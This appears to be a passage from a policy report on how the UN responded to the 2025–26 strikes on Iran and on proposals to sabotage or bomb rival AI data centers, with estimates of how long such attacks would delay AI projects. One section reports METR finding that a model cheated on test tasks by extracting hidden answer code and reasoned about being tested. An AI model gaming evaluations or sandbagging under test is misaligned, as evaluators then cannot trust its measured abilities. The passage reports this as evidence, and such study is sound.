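The UN Security Council met on 13 June 2025, the day of Israel's first strikes, and took no action. Mike Wagenheim, a correspondent for the news agency JNS, thought the United States would probably veto any attempt to punish Israel. After American bombers joined the attack, the United States could also have vetoed a resolution condemning its own strikes. Iran asked the UN to condemn Israel and the United States and cited Resolution 487, the Council's unanimous condemnation of the Osiraq raid, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025).

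The United States voted for that resolution in 1981 and told the Security Council that a state's military capacity to destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis" for defensive force. In 2025 it bombed Iran with the stated aim of destroying the country's capacity to enrich uranium.

During the second war, the UN Security Council passed a resolution against Iran. *Resolution 2817* (2026), adopted on 11 March, dealt with Iranian missile and drone attacks on the Gulf states. The Center for Israel Education (2026) quotes it as condemning "egregious" attacks and affirming the right of self-defence against them. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had condemned Israel's attack on Iran the year before, were among the states behind the complaint. Their objection to Iran's attacks does not necessarily mean that they had changed their minds about Israel's attack.

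The General Assembly offered a way around a Security Council veto. Under a procedure called Uniting for Peace, it can recommend collective action, including force, when the Council is deadlocked. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a Just Security response to a later article by Shany and Cohen, says the United States and Israel never asked the Assembly to do so. The response argues that they would have lost there, and that they would not have found nine votes in the Council even if nobody had used a veto.

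Meanwhile, UN sanctions on Iran returned in late September 2025. The Security Council had lifted them in its 2015 resolution endorsing the nuclear agreement, but any remaining party to the agreement could trigger their return by alleging a serious breach. They would resume after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August, before their right to do so expired in October. Iran, Russia and China rejected the restoration as invalid, and NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, still described it as disputed in September 2026.

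Within four months of the first attack, UN sanctions were back in force against Iran, but none had been imposed on its attackers. This apparent reversal of 1981 is limited evidence about the strikes, because the sanctions concerned Iran's nuclear commitments and did not authorise anyone to use force. They also returned through a procedure designed so that Russia and China could not block them.

### The referral of September 2026

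The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement the day before Israel attacked. The agency's statute requires the Board to report such a finding to the Security Council, but the Board put this off for more than a year. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors of the eventual referral said the Board had waited to give Iran time to change course, but that Iran had not done so.

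On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Murphy (2026) notes in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that this was the first such report in 20 years, and that the finding behind it predated the dispute over access to the bombed sites. Iran blamed American and Israeli aggression for the situation and rejected the referral's legal basis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that new sanctions were possible but unlikely, because Russia and China could veto them.

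The IAEA Board's support for censuring Iran grew slightly after the bombing, from 19 votes in June 2025 to 21 in June 2026 and 23 that September. The June 2026 resolution demanded information about Iran's uranium. Some of the Board's members change every year, so the increase is weak evidence that any government changed its position. None of these resolutions approved the attacks, and the September one backed a diplomatic settlement, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

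Still, the Board condemned the attacker after the 1981 strike on Osiraq, whereas in 2026 it reported Iran, the country whose inspected sites had been bombed. The main reason is probably that Iran was in breach of its safeguards obligations and Iraq, as far as inspectors knew, was not. But a breach of safeguards is a matter for the IAEA and the Security Council, and it doesn't give any single state the right to attack.

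### Is the rule weakening?

One interpretation of these responses is that the ban on force is weakening. In March 2026 Shany and Cohen suggested that the mild Western reaction reflected frustration with rules that leave threatened states without help. As their critics summarise the argument, this might revive an old right of "self-preservation", which would not require a state to show an actual or imminent attack. Shany and Cohen said they would find a consensus for such a right "highly problematic", but thought lawyers should take the frustration seriously.

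The evidence better fits the other reading, that governments have become more tolerant of particular attacks without accepting a general right to make them. Israel and the United States mostly argued that they were responding to an attack or were already at war, and neither asked other states to accept a new right of preventive attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by claiming one of the rule's exceptions. The governments that backed Israel also spoke of self-defence, and 57 states said that the Charter had been violated.

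The Security Council's silence on the 2025 strikes is little evidence for either side of the legal argument, because the votes may have changed since 1981 for reasons other than governments' views of the law. In 1981 the United States could help write the resolution condemning Israel's strike on Iraq's Osiraq reactor, but in 2025 it was defending Israel's strikes and then its own. Iran had also fired missiles at Israel before the 2025 strikes, which Iraq had not done before Osiraq.

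But if a rule's exceptions grow large enough, it can weaken without anyone openly rejecting it. Rubinstein's theory would let a state that once lawfully fought another resume the war years later without showing that an attack was imminent or force was necessary. He also says in a footnote that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack may come before the enemy has a weapon, which is almost exactly the argument for preventive war. His critics doubt that the United States would accept either argument from a rival. If other governments start making these arguments, the case for the first reading will become much stronger.

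Other states' tolerance of the strikes may matter more than legal doctrine to a government considering a strike. In the attack condition, this tolerance lowers C, because an attacker with a veto, or an ally with one, can expect the Security Council to do nothing. It does not protect the attacker from the target's missiles, or its neighbours from a closed strait.

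## Proposals to sabotage or strike AI projects, 2023–2026

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and both can veto Security Council resolutions. The Council therefore could not condemn either country for attacking the other's AI projects, just as it could not condemn the United States for bombing Iran. No government has openly attacked a rival's AI projects, but since 2023 several writers have proposed such attacks or predicted that rival states would threaten them.

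The proposals differ in purpose. Some call for force to enforce a ban that many states had agreed on. Others predict that rival states will threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance. Still others call for the United States to act alone to stay ahead of China. These aims conflict, since a ban would stop American projects as well as Chinese ones.

Most of these writers worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. There is no agreed test for either.

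### A ban enforced by air strikes

In March 2023 Time published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He expected superintelligence built by anything like current methods to kill everyone on Earth. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, with no exception for their own armed forces.

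Yudkowsky proposed that governments sign agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad and track every AI chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He thought they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

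Yudkowsky wanted a group of states to enforce a rule that they also obeyed. Israel's attack on Osiraq is not a precedent for this, because Israel acted alone, did not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and had no treaty authorizing the attack. But Yudkowsky's example is a country that never joined the agreement, and a treaty does not normally bind outsiders, so a strike on such a country would still need some other legal basis.

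Yudkowsky's case depends mainly on H in the attack condition, p × d × H > C, where H is the harm if the project succeeds. If that harm is human extinction, even a small chance of preventing it can justify a terrible war. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that the work would continue elsewhere, has no reason to accept such a war for that reason.

### The case for getting there first

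In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for almost the opposite policy in "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of his long online essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States and its allies to build superintelligence before China did. He thought superintelligence would leave older armed forces hopelessly outclassed within years and could even let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch. For example, better sensors might find the quietest submarines, and huge numbers of tiny drones might sabotage the missiles.

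Aschenbrenner argued for an American lead rather than for bombing China. But a Chinese leader who believed his forecast would have a strong reason to stop the United States before it finished.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, started from that reaction. Its authors were Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predicted that rival states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after being attacked.

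*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that if only one state had superintelligence, it might quickly invent weapons that no one else could resist, and its rivals could not rely on its promises not to use them. In the paper's account, the most likely way to gain such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. A lead of a few months could then become too large to close. The builder might also lose control of the AI, so even its allies would have reason to worry. Rivals could act on these fears by attacking the project, because advanced AI depends on enormous, expensive data centers that are hard to hide or put underground.

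A worried state would begin with espionage, then turn to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only if those failed. To keep this arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see what goes on inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja add international verification and talks to clarify red lines, the steps that would provoke an attack. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection as a drastic escalation.

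Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country that wants MAIM to work should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see its projects and disrupt them. But weaker security also makes it easier for criminals to copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, and it is hard to make a project vulnerable only to foreign governments.

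*Superintelligence Strategy* presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a description of a situation that already exists, not as a call for attacks. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether the paper was making a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of the paper who replied under their article agreed that it could have been clearer, and described MAIM as a prediction that states can and will disrupt dangerous projects, together with advice to keep those projects vulnerable. Governments that followed this advice would help keep attacks possible, though the advice is not a call to carry them out.

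Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program, though by the usual definitions it would be prevention. The comparison also raises doubt about whether MAIM would deter states. Iran had known for years that Israel might bomb its enrichment plants, but it kept enriching uranium until Israel bombed them.

### Doubts about the threat

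Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, doubt that China could credibly threaten American AI projects. The 2018 US nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than a nuclear war.

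Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American policy to argue that a vague threat can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They may be right, but their argument supports Wildeford and Delaney at least as much, because if vague American threats have protected the power grid from China, they should protect data centers too.

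Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller (who led the 2006 study of striking first) and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its AI development. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state that halted would lose its program, while one that ignored the threat would at worst lose it to sabotage. David Abecassis also thinks that sabotage would not hurt a determined rival enough to deter it.

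Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat makes racing more expensive, because a state that ignores it must spend heavily on protection. This reply works only if protection is expensive and not very effective. In a made-up example, superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 15, and rivals have an 80% chance of stopping it. The state can expect to gain 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5, so it goes ahead. If protection costs another 10 and does nothing, the state can expect to lose 5, so it stops. But if that protection cuts the rivals' chance of success to 70%, the state can expect to gain 0.3 × 100 − 25 = 5, so it goes ahead.

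They also think MAIM would be useful even against a state that could not be deterred. The threat might push that state towards less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would show everyone else what it intended.

Another disagreement is about where the red lines would be. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to be a red line and propose the intelligence recursion instead. Delaney thinks even this is fuzzy, because companies can automate research bit by bit. Abecassis fears that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months or years.

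If talks fail to settle the red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja expect limited early sabotage to show where those lines are. That could work if the target understands the message and believes the sabotage will stop once it complies. The sabotage could also look like the start of a war. Stuxnet is a poor model for such a signal, because its makers wanted Iran's engineers to think their centrifuges were breaking on their own.

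Rehman and his colleagues also warn that poor intelligence about a rival's progress might lead a state to attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold raises a similar worry about sudden advances. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that escalation is unavoidable without cooperation, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it could not disrupt its rivals or steal their models.

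Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) did not create the risk of mistaken attacks, but its advice to keep data centers easy to sabotage could increase that risk. In Debs and Monteiro's model, mistaken attacks become more common when the means of attack are more effective. Following MAIM's advice would have that effect unless inspections improved a great deal at the same time.

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this better describes a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand what superintelligence could do. Wildeford and Delaney note that people currently see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable.

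### The odds that sabotage would restrain the United States

Delaney later broke MAIM's prediction into three claims and gave each a probability. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the attacker, although the roles could be reversed. Each probability is conditional on the claims above it in the table being true.

| Claim | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it | Probability |
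|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | a small lead could grow very fast once AI does the research | China's nuclear weapons would be hard to disable completely | about 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | China would not trust American promises | China would fear escalation | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | the work could continue at protected or scattered sites | about 60% |

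Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney treats the numbers as rough. They also imply a roughly 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks succeed and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome would not necessarily lead to a world war, but it is the one most likely to.

Wildeford and Delaney estimate in their joint article that China is about six months behind the United States, so a six-month delay to American projects would roughly erase the American lead if Chinese work continued meanwhile. Delaney thinks this would probably provoke the United States, and that China would do better to offer to slow down too.

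China may be able to keep up by stealing an American model, which Wildeford and Delaney think it could very likely do if it wanted to. The defender who replied to them counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it also narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would be much less likely to start a war than bombing a data center. But it would not slow AI down, so it would not satisfy someone whose main fear is losing control of superintelligence. A stolen model also might not be enough for China to catch up, because China has fewer chips to run it on.

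### War to keep a monopoly

RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AGI gets closer. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also at RAND, studied whether that race might lead to a preventive war. They found this unlikely, but thought a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

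The attack condition suggests why. A state that wants to stop a rival's AGI project has to guess whether the project will succeed and how much power AGI would bring, but a state that already has AGI knows that it can be built and has seen some of what it can do. If AGI has also given that state better weapons, an attack would be more likely to succeed, which raises d, and the rival would be less able to retaliate, which lowers C.

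Moral objections and a shortage of bombs both weighed against an American attack on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. A state with AGI might have the same moral objections but not the same military weakness. If leaders expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to attack, they have a stronger reason to act before any state gains one.

RAND has also built a mathematical model of how a state decides whether to speed up work on AGI. In the model, the state weighs the advantage it expects from being first against the risks it sees, including losing control of AGI, giving non-experts the means to make weapons of mass destruction, and a great-power crisis that turns into war. A threat of sabotage adds to these risks, which is how MAIM is supposed to restrain a state. But the state can also infer from such a threat that its rivals think AGI would be decisive, which could make being first look even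 more valuable.

### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive a rival's AI advances instead of threatening to stop them. They want to make the country's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. If a rival's breakthrough would not be fatal, a government would have less reason to start a war over one.

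Frelinger and Mueller want AI infrastructure to withstand attack, while MAIM requires it to remain vulnerable. Both positions draw on the Cold War, when mutual assured destruction relied on cities that neither side could protect and nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. MAIM treats AI projects like the cities, while the rideout strategy treats them more like the forces. The better comparison depends on what the projects are for. Protecting a data center that mainly supports the economy and defence is reasonable, but protecting one that is about to give its owner overwhelming power would frighten everyone else.

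The rideout strategy also offers little protection against a superintelligence that nobody can control. People who worry most about that usually argue for restraint. They point out that a system powerful enough to defeat the great powers' armed forces would also endanger its builder, so a government that believes AI could provide such power should fear racing to build it. Restraint doesn't depend on threats, but each side would need a way to check that the other had slowed down. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one favours MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual threats will eventually push states to accept verification.

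### The CNAS report

Talk of attacking AI projects reached many more people in August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report on AGI and competition with China. An article CNAS posted the previous December had mentioned military pre-emption as one extreme in the debate and urged humility, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible (CNAS 2025).

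CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), whose lead author is the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. Its nine recommendations include holding an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China, and notes that in May 2026 the two countries' leaders told their representatives to set one up for AI.

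TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's discussion of specific options, which covers sabotage and cyberattacks before bombing. The report suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls missile and bomb attacks the most dangerous option. One quoted passage refers to sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", which suggests that the same options would be open to China if the United States were ahead.

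According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes said at an online event on 3 September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centers. The newspaper added that his report covers preventive strikes before China has AGI and the risk that they would start a general war. The Star carried the story in Malaysia as *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

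CNAS wants an exercise that tests intervention against China, which is not the same as recommending an attack. Robert Johnson studied the option of bombing China's nuclear sites in 1964 and argued against it, and an exercise on AGI might lead to a similar conclusion. RAND already runs exercises in which participants play the senior officials who advise an American president during an AI crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on a series built around a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants in these exercises consider how the United States should respond to a range of developments, rather than focusing on intervention against China.

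Some of CNAS's own findings weaken the case for intervening. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power and might sometimes fail. It adds that AGI may not arrive at one identifiable moment or in a way that outsiders can see. It also doubts that China's AI community shares Silicon Valley's main goal of building AGI. In the attack condition, these findings lower both H and p and make it harder to know when to act.

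William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, told the South China Morning Post that strikes based on how China might use its data centers would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not trying to stop an AI project, so the attacks are little evidence of whether a government would start a war to stop one.

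### Chinese reactions

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times condemned the CNAS report. Its article *Military strikes on China’s data centers* called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It described the report as evidence that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had moved from rules to fantasies of force, and warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could become targets if others may label them a strategic threat. It also noted that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy in the White House, and expressed fear that such ideas could become official policy.

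Huaqiao Wang, a Chinese-language news site for readers abroad, was also critical but noted that a think tank's report is not an American government decision. It added that China wants military uses of AI to remain under human control.

MAIM predicts that China would attack American data centers if the United States came close to superintelligence, but neither article suggests this. Delaney also notes that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Public commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis, and a government planning sabotage is unlikely to announce it in a newspaper. But deterrence requires a rival to know about the threat, and China would find it awkward to threaten such attacks openly after its state press had compared them to terrorism.

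## How far the nuclear cases carry over to AI

A government that took up one of these proposals would face the same problems that Israel and the United States faced over Iraq, Syria and Iran. It would have to decide when a rival's AI project had become dangerous enough to attack, find a legal basis for the attack, and judge how long the attack would delay the project.

### Measuring the danger

Before Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, the IAEA had estimated Iran's stock of enriched uranium to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for AI. Governments have not agreed on what to measure, and no international body has the right to inspect AI companies.

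The nearest thing to an inspection is testing by outside groups that companies invite to examine their models. One of these groups, METR, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored its attempts to cheat.

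| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying instead on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

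IAEA inspectors also work with gaps and disputed figures, but uranium's weight doesn't change because someone is inspecting it, while an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about being tested, so a future model might score lower than it could or hide behaviour that would worry the testers.

AI companies also decide for themselves what counts as dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, the company announced that the model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out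 new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

OpenAI wrote this definition, arranged the tests and judged the results. Astra had a perfect score on one existing test, but OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained the answers, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The company treated the result as a reason to strengthen its safeguards and limit access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. A foreign government could conclude from the same announcement that an American company had built a powerful weapon. If a company announced nothing, that government would also have no way to check whether the company had built a model with similar abilities.

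People disagreed about the nuclear threat too, even when they had the same measurements. Everyone accepted that Iran had roughly the same number of kilograms of enriched uranium, but estimates of how soon it could have a weapon ranged from 15 days to three years. They disagreed mainly about what Iran's leader would decide.

AI adds further uncertainty. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival may be unsure whether AI could ever give a country overwhelming power, whether the United States is on track to get that power, and whether it would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If a rival gives each of these a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones are true, p in the attack condition is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Even if perfect tests showed that the United States was certainly on track, p would be only 0.25. With the invented values used earlier, an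 attack is worthwhile only if p is above 0.30.

The end of a model's training is roughly equivalent to the reactor start-up date that served as Israel's deadline at Osiraq and al-Kibar. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy the weights to other sites, and bombing the original data center will no longer eliminate the model. An attacker who wanted to stop a particular model would therefore have to strike before training ended, when even the company could not be sure what the model would be able to do.

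### What outsiders can see

AI projects may be easier to observe from outside than the trouble with tests suggests. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence project would probably be too large for a state to keep secret. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) says that a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. A large data center is therefore hard to hide, much more like a reactor than a centrifuge hall.

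Researchers already track large AI data centers using public information. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), puts OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, at about 100,000 Nvidia chips and more than 200 megawatts by December 2025. A government with spy satellites could presumably track these sites more closely.

A site's power use shows roughly how much computing it does, but very little about what the computing is for. The same kinds of chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would not be part of the wider economy. That may hold for the separate government project they had in mind, modelled on the Manhattan Project, but it poorly describes today's leading American developers, which are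 private companies with millions of users. Delaney also notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to both economic and military power.

At al-Kibar, American analysts saw a large building in satellite images years before photographs from inside confirmed that it was a reactor. Monitoring AI projects would probably require the same combination of satellites and spies. Delaney thinks that American companies' security is too weak to keep China from following their technical work, but that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is far harder than tracking its development.

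### Self-defence against a data center

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI model may be or how much compute a state may use to train one. A government that attacked a rival's data center would therefore need to rely on self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack.

The strict reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter rules out a preventive strike on an AI project. The middle reading does too, unless someone is preparing to use the model in an attack. If a state had finished a model and was about to use it to disable its enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could credibly claim that an attack was imminent, but that claim would rest on the planned attack rather than on the model's training.

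The widest reading of self-defense allows a state to use its last chance to avert an attack. Under that reading, a great power might be able to show that its rival was hostile, but it would have more trouble showing that the capability it feared would exist in the foreseeable future. Everyone has known since 1945 that nuclear weapons work, but Patell and Guest write that it is "not at all clear" that AI could give a state lasting dominance over the others.

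Self-defence is an even weaker justification when the fear is that the builder will lose control of its AI. The danger could be enormous, but it would come from an accident rather than a planned attack. A government might have a strong moral argument for acting and still have no good claim under Article 51.

To claim necessity, the attacker would have to show that peaceful means could not have worked. Patell and Guest describe several that nobody has seriously tried, such as a public American commitment to respect other countries' sovereignty and rules that stop AI systems from helping to violate it. They admit that a rival might not believe these promises. A commitment that binds a country today may mean little once it has overwhelming power, and its leaders or their aims may change. Still, a state that attacked before exploring such measures would have a weaker claim of necessity than Israel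 had in 1981, when it had at least spent years appealing to France and Italy.

Proportionality is harder to show for a data center than for Osiraq, an unfinished research reactor on which few people depended. A commercial data center may serve banks, shops and government offices in several countries. The law of armed conflict allows attacks on a building with both civilian and military uses if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians. Intended future use can count as a contribution to military action, but the attacker needs evidence of that intention, and the presence of a very capable model is not enough evidence.

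Iran's conduct in 2026 shows how easily a government can stretch these rules. According to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*, an article of uncertain origin, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain because it did work for the US military. If true, that reason is at least relevant under these rules. Vogt and Kollars report that Iran later declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate targets. An attacker cannot lawfully treat a whole company as a target, because it has to justify striking each site.

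A treaty on AI could set a limit and provide inspectors to check it, but it would not by itself permit an attack. Iraq and Iran both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and even a proven breach of safeguards gave no other state the right to bomb them. A treaty might make a unilateral strike harder to justify, since the attacker would have to explain why it had not used the treaty's procedures first. Members could agree in advance to let others destroy a forbidden data center, but lawyers dispute whether such consent remains valid if the government concerned later objects.

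A Security Council mandate would make a bigger difference, because the state carrying out the strike would not need to show that it faced an imminent attack. But the United States and China would veto any mandate against themselves. A mandate is therefore realistic only against countries without a veto, and the United States would probably also use its veto to protect a foreign site that its own companies were using.

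### How long an attack would delay a project

Osiraq was a single reactor that Iraq could not replace without French help. Bombs can destroy an AI project's chips and power supply, but its trained models and technical knowledge are much harder to eliminate.

A trained model's weights, like Iran's 60% enriched uranium, preserve work already done. But a company can keep copies of its weights at several sites, whereas each kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, and much of Iran's is probably behind blocked tunnels at Isfahan. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose advanced systems include models that anyone in the world can download. An attack on China would not remove copies already downloaded elsewhere. Researchers have also published many of the methods for building such models, so the knowledge would survive an attack even more widely than it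 did in Iraq.

An attack on chips could still slow the next model. A simple formula gives a first estimate. Suppose a country's stock of AI compute doubles every T months, an attack destroys a share f of it, and the surviving stock then grows at the old rate. The country returns to its earlier level after

t = T × log2(1 / (1 − f))

months. If the attack destroys half, the stock must double once, so the delay is T. If it destroys nine-tenths, the stock must grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings, or 3.3T.

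The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months. A project growing at that rate would be set back about seven months if it lost half its computing capacity, and about 23 months if it lost nine-tenths.

The formula assumes that a country left with a tenth of its compute adds compute at only a tenth of the planned pace. This may overstate the delay, since the chips the country had ordered would still arrive if the factories were intact. If deliveries continue as planned, the delay is T × log2(1 + f), which is much shorter.

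| Share destroyed | Delay if growth shrinks with the stock | Delay if planned deliveries continue |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9 months | 2.3 months |
| 50% | 7.0 months | 4.1 months |
| 75% | 14.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 90% | 23.3 months | 6.5 months |

In the last column, the delay cannot exceed seven months, because the deliveries planned for the next seven months equal the country's entire existing stock of compute. The delay is shorter for later goals, so a country that lost nine-tenths of its compute would reach four times its old level only about two months late. What happens to new supply therefore matters more than the share destroyed.

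Both columns assume that the attacker strikes once, that electricity and chip supplies are intact, and that the country has somewhere to put the new chips. The last assumption is doubtful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and about 22 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Many sites are already under construction, but the delay could be longer than either column shows if an attack destroyed those too or frightened off investors.

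A government could also shorten the delay from an attack by giving its leading AI project a larger share of the surviving compute. Suppose the project uses 20% of the national compute and an attack destroys 75% of the total. If the government gives it 80% of what survives, the project will have 0.8 × 25% = 20% of the original total, as much as before. The attack would badly hurt everyone else who used those chips without delaying the project.

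Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result. If they halve it every 12 months, a figure invented for illustration, the combined doubling time is 4.4 months instead of seven. On the formula's original assumption, losing half the compute would then set progress back 4.4 months, and losing nine-tenths would set it back about 15. This somewhat overstates the speed of recovery, because researchers need compute to discover better methods.

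On these assumptions, one successful attack would cause a delay of between zero and about two years. Robert Johnson expected a strike on China in 1964 to cause a delay of four or five years. But a short delay may matter more in AI, since Wildeford and Delaney put the American lead over China at only about six months. An attack would achieve less for someone who fears superintelligence wherever it is built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. If that share still holds, destroying all such compute outside the United States would set back the world's stock by only about three months.

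### Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers

The only wartime evidence on how data centers recover comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Fortune (2026) reported that drones directly hit two in the UAE and that another landed near the third, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry research body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

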